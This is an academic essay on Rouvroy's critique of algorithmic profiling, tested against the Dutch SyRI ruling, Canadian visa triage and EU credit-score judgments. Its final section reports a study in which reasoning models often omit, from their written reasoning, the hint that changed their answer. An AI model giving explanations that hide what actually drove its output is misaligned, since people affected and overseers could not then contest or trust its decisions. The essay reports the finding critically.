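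Older forms of government also continue alongside algorithmic governmentality. The European Union's 2018 regulation on travel authorisations provides for an algorithm that profiles applicants, but people still apply under published rules and receive a yes or no decision. Rouvroy allows for this when she writes of the "adjunction or substitution" of algorithmic governmentality, meaning that it may supplement political government or replace it, although in her starker statements she assumes replacement.

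Two examples she gave in 2014 are a partial reply. A judge deciding on early release can ignore the software's recommendation, but will personally bear the blame if the prisoner reoffends. An insurer might search online forums for victims of domestic violence and refuse them life insurance. A woman it turns down can still leave her partner and live to ninety, but the insurer has treated her as almost dead already, and she has lost the benefit of an undecided future.

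These harms are real, but the people harmed can still disobey. In a 2020 interview that Warnsholdt quotes, Rouvroy said that modified environments make behaviour "no longer obligatory but necessary". That is a good description of the restricted car but a poor one of the risk score. Her argument about pre-emption therefore applies to a fairly small part of profiling. The complaint that organisations judge people in advance, without hearing them, applies to much more of it.

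Rouvroy also rather idealises the court. Hearings are expensive, and a confident speaker with a lawyer will present her case better than a frightened one without. If the office has already stopped the claimant's payments, she may lose her flat while she waits eight months for a hearing. Slowness protects her only if the office has to keep paying in the meantime, a condition Rouvroy does not mention.

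Stiegler's remark in the debate that "the law is a promise" partly answers this question. He said a judge knows that the world is unfair and will stay unfair, and the question is what people want it to be. Someone who loses because she could not afford a lawyer can still complain that the court broke its promise of a fair hearing. But Rouvroy tends to compare an ideal of law with profiling as she fears it works, rather than with an ideal of profiling, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is.

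### Accidental virtues and open futures

Lazar offers a better explanation of why law's defects might be worth having. He calls a moral benefit an "accidental virtue" when people get it without effort because a practice has some limitation. In his example, insurers cannot tell who will be unlucky, so the lucky have to subsidise the unlucky. Once genetic sequencing or something similar reveals who the unlucky are, the subsidy can stop. Rouvroy's story about domestic violence has the same structure.

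Lazar argues that law has two virtues, both of which arise because governments cannot force everyone to comply all the time. They have to publish their rules, which lets people criticise them, and they have to rely on voluntary compliance, which lets people resist. Those who govern through software need neither publication nor voluntary compliance, because they can make people follow rules they do not know exist.

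This supports Rouvroy's defence, but it also makes courts less special. If publicity and the chance to resist are by-products of law's limitations, people could in principle build them into other systems deliberately, though with drawbacks. Lazar thinks that algorithmic power can be legitimate if the people subject to it have authorised it and can hold it to account. Rouvroy looks for resistance outside the system, but she also says that people could use technology to "re-enchant the common", so her view and Lazar's may be closer than they first appear.

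Warnsholdt asks whether critique can survive prediction. Her title, "How is history possible a priori?", is a question from Kant, who answered that it is possible when the soothsayer brings about the events he foretells. She distinguishes older statistical forecasts, which assign probabilities and leave the future open, from algorithmic prediction, which is supposed to foretell particular events. Critics need an open future because they argue that things could be otherwise. Warnsholdt concludes only that people have begun to describe the future as closed, not that it is. She adds that critique is much older than the Enlightenment and has not always depended on the modern idea of the subject, so it may come to depend on a different idea of the subject, though she does not say which.

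Rouvroy's distinction depends heavily on how people treat a prediction. A fraud score is a probability, and most of the invented office's flags were wrong. Officials who remember this have good reason to ask the claimant what happened, and the claimant can then challenge the score using ideas about fairness she already has.

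## Has profiling proved impossible to contest?

Rouvroy thinks there would be no room for such a challenge even if the office showed the claimant everything it knew. She calls algorithmic governmentality "without negativity", by which she means that it includes no process for objecting to what it produces. A scoring system has no equivalent of a court's appeals or a parliament's opposition. A tool that shows the claimant her profile, or hides some of her data, does not give her anyone to argue with.

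A single successful challenge would refute the literal claim that profiling is impossible to contest. But Rouvroy also writes that recalcitrance "must come from outside", and she counts courts as outside. A lawsuit that stops a profiling system would show that people can contest profiling, but it would also fit her view that they need a court to do it. So it matters who brings the challenge, what they find out, and whether anyone who was profiled gets to speak.

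### What data rights do not reach

The chapter dismisses data protection law in half a sentence, as individualistic and ineffective. Rouvroy (2016) explained this view more fully in *Of Data and Men*, which advised the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, on what big data would require. The Council was then revising its data protection treaty, Convention 108.

Rouvroy's main difficulty was that a profile isn't about any one person. Suppose an insurer learns from its existing customers that people who shop online at three in the morning tend to pay late. It can then apply the pattern to a new customer after a single such purchase. That customer may be entitled to see and correct her own records, but the pattern came from other people's. For the purpose of profiling, Rouvroy writes, "our neighbours' data are as good as our own". She considers whether people should therefore have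 rights over their neighbours' data, but rejects the idea as unmanageable because many people could claim the same record.

Rouvroy is equally doubtful about consent. Drawing on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, she argues that people keep default settings because changing them takes effort, they assume somebody competent chose them, and they fear losing a service they already enjoy. She calls the requirement of free and informed consent "purely illusory", but also suggests ways to strengthen it, such as having people opt in rather than out.

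Rouvroy's most interesting proposal was to give people a right to the reasons for a decision about them, stated in view of their own circumstances. The draft treaty instead gave them a right to know the reasoning behind the processing of their data. She thought this unrealistic for self-learning systems, which find patterns that nobody can turn into a narrative. Under the draft, a benefits office might explain how its software weighs changes of address. Under her version, an official would have to say why this claimant, who moved to escape a violent partner, should lose her payments, and could not cite the score as the reason.

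Rouvroy wrote that this requirement "ensures that decisions can be challenged". This is hard to reconcile with the chapter and looks like a softening of her position. The two could be consistent if she still expected nothing from transparency and was putting a person who must answer for the decision back into the process. The proposal has a weakness, because an official who trusts the score can write reasons afterwards to fit it. The states that adopted the modernised convention in 2018 kept the wording she had criticised.

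In 2020 Rouvroy told the Green European Journal that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was "too focused on the individual". She said companies gain power more by modelling how large numbers of people may behave than by identifying anyone. She asked the EU for strong competition law, suitable fines, and investment in European databases and expertise. She also wanted rules on where data come from, where they go and how they may be used, comparing data to toxic waste that has to be managed long after its first use.

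Two years later, in a published conversation with Athanasiadou and Klumbytė, Rouvroy went further. She proposed that consent to data processing should be a collective right as well as an individual one, on the principle that governments need the consent of the governed. She also wondered, "very tentatively", about a transnational constitution that would bind companies as well as states. She had little hope for the EU's proposed AI Act, in which she saw the dogma that growth and well-being depend on the value created by data.

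A collective right would at least apply to the pattern itself, which no individual's data rights cover. But Rouvroy does not explain who would vote or how, and a majority can consent to something that harms only a minority. Most Dutch voters, for instance, had little reason to fear a fraud-detection system that authorities used only in poor districts.

### SyRI: a victory without disclosure

That system was SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the law allowed the tax authority, municipalities, welfare agencies, the police and other bodies to combine data from 17 broad categories. A foundation called the Information Bureau replaced people's names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the names in the suspicious cases and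 sent these to the Ministry of Social Affairs for further examination. Those who remained after this review were the subject of a "risk notification", which marked them as worth investigating.

The government published a few examples of what might count as suspicious: two people living together but registered at different addresses, a bank balance rising sharply within a year, or someone owning several garages and having owned several vehicles. It kept secret the actual risk model, the algorithm that applied it, and the ministry's method of examining the results. It refused to give these details even to Parliament, saying fraudsters could use them to escape detection. Nobody had a duty to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or flagged them.

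Six organisations sued the state, including a group of human rights lawyers, two privacy groups, a council representing benefit claimants and a large trade union. Two well-known writers joined them, but the court ruled their claims inadmissible on procedural grounds. The claimants relied mainly on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Philip Alston, then the United Nations rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a supporting letter. *Talking to Machines* (Milan, 2024) quotes his warning that SyRI could harm poor people's rights "without according them due process".

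In February 2020 the court in The Hague held that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and respecting private life. The judges found the law too opaque for anyone to verify that the intrusion was necessary. They also saw a risk of bias against people with low incomes or an immigrant background. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. Some members of Parliament later said they should not have passed the law without a debate.

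The claimants won even though they learned very little about how SyRI worked. The state told the court hardly more than it had already published. Koops treats such ignorance as the obstacle to contesting a decision, but in The Hague it became the main argument against the system. Besides complaining about misclassified people, the claimants asked whether the state should be linking these files and searching whole districts for suspects at all, which is critique in the sense Rouvroy takes from Foucault.

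People can contest profiling, and do so successfully. Milan cites Rouvroy and Berns on algorithmic governmentality but does not apply their theory to SyRI, so comparing the two is an extrapolation. Still, the case fits Rouvroy's defence of law fairly well. The court gave people a place to dispute a norm, and the process was slow, with the ruling coming six years after the Dutch data protection authority had criticised the plan. But nobody whom SyRI had flagged explained their own circumstances to the court, such as why they owned three garages. Organisations spoke for the profiled people, and the judges examined a statute rather than individual cases.

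The victory was also narrow. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that a similar system might survive in court if the government explained it better. SyRI also may not have been a case of data behaviourism. The court saw no sign that the authorities were using data mining in practice, although the law would have allowed it. The published indicators are ordinary suspicions that an inspector could have written down, each with a guess about what the person was hiding. The case is therefore better evidence about secret government databases than about profiles that nobody devised.

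### Canada: guessing at the criteria

Canada has published much more about the system its immigration department uses to sort applications for temporary visas. The software ranks applications by complexity and can find the simpler ones eligible, but only officers can refuse an application. The department says officers see neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis. The model is a decision tree, a series of branching questions that a person can follow. Reviewers from the National Research Council suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

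In *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), Das, Ahmed and colleagues compared this official account with what applicants wrote to each other. They analysed the Council's review and the department's impact assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions on risks and 41 on safeguards. They also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and used software to sort them by topic into 42 groups. They closely read the three groups that specifically concerned temporary visas, which held about 5% of the posts. This sample is small and leaves out applicants who never post, so it is better evidence of what some people do than of how many do it.

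In the posts, people mostly tried to infer the criteria. One writer described a friend who needed a transit visa for a four-hour layover and reported having C$1,500 for it. The refusal letter said his finances were insufficient, and the writer asked whether that sum was "not enough". Others asked how much money to show in a bank account, whether a US visa would speed things up, or whether a family should apply together. They advised each other to document property and approved leave from work, and not to hint at any wish to settle in Canada. They also compared official waiting times with their own. One noted that the posted time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390, and another had just heard back after 270.

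The study bears on Rouvroy's argument but does not test it. Canada's disclosures made the system easier for reviewers to inspect but did little for applicants, which is consistent with her doubts about transparency. Applicants mostly asked how to satisfy the criteria and seldom whether the criteria were legitimate, so there was little critique in her sense. The study reports no change to the system as a result of their discussions.

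However, the posts are evidence against another of her claims, that people would not conform in advance to profiles they could not understand. These applicants tried to conform to criteria they had guessed from other people's refusals. The guesses may be wrong, and Das and colleagues point out that they help people with typical cases more than those with unusual ones. An Afghan living in Kuwait, for example, will find fewer comparable stories. Conforming to a guessed rule may be worse than conforming to a known one, because people give things up without knowing whether it helps.

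It's also unclear how much of this is due to the software. Visa applicants swapped advice long before anyone automated the sorting, and the refusals that puzzled them came from officers. The system mainly affects how long people wait, which can matter a great deal. One woman was trying to get her parents to Canada before she gave birth in November, and feared a second refusal would hurt their chances later.

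In the 2020 interview Rouvroy said that online outrage "feeds algorithmic capitalism", and that opposition works when people meet to make something tangible. That seems too dismissive of these forums, where strangers read each other's refusal letters and try to help. The forums come fairly close to what she calls the common. But no official has to read the posts or reply to them, and a hearing would add that obligation.

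### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

Individuals have had more success challenging credit scores under the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. If a company is allowed to make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has agreed, the company must let that person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that a Dutch court first recognised a right to an explanation under the GDPR in 2021. The EU's Court of Justice has since issued two rulings that apply across the Union.

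The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that the decision was the lender's. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have been left without a full explanation, since the lender could not explain the score and the agency claimed to have made no decision.

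Rouvroy described much the same problem in 2016. Staff who ignore an automatic recommendation have to justify themselves, like the judge in her early-release example, so a recommendation can end up deciding the case. The ruling recognises this effect in law, at least for scores that lenders rely on heavily.

The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the agency had made the assessment. In February 2025 the Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, in a form an ordinary person could understand. A formula alone would not be enough, though it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to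 show the material to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

These rulings answer part of Rouvroy's objection that nobody can put into words how such a system reaches its results. A company can tell a customer that she would have got the contract with a different postcode, even if it can't describe every step of the calculation. This is not yet a reason, because it doesn't explain why postcodes should matter, but it gives her something to dispute. She may well ask why the company judges people by where their neighbours live. The explanation would then have led to critique, which Rouvroy did not expect transparency to do.

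The people who had been scored brought these challenges themselves, but they did so after losing the loan or the contract, and they needed lawyers and several courts. The Court spent more than two years on the Austrian case. It ruled on what the agencies had to disclose, so neither customer was there to explain their finances.

Article 86 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, comes closer to what Rouvroy had asked for. It covers decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk systems, including many of those used for credit, public benefits and migration. People significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final choice. Rouvroy had also proposed fitting the explanation to the person's own circumstances, but Article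 86 does not require this.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for this right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. It also proposed changing Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### Systems that ask for reasons and give them

Rouvroy wrote the chapter before language models could hold a conversation, so applying it to them is an extrapolation. At first sight, they don't fit her picture of profilers who never ask anyone anything. A benefits office using a language model could invite the claimant to explain her four moves in her own words, and the model could reply with reasons.

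These reasons, however, may have little to do with what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions that included a hint about the answer. When a model changed its answer to follow the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and the experiment did not involve decisions about people, but it shows that a fluent explanation can leave out what changed the answer. Such an explanation would hardly satisfy the Court's demand for the principles actually applied.

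People also give reasons that were not their real ones. Rouvroy can't object to this as such, since she does not require people's accounts of themselves to be true. Her better argument is that somebody has to answer for the account. If an official tells a claimant that she lost her payments because of a missing form, she can produce the form, and the official then has to restore the payments or find another reason in front of her. If a model generated the same explanation, it may just generate a different one when she produces the form. Whether she has contested the decision depends on whether someone at the office must answer for the first reason.
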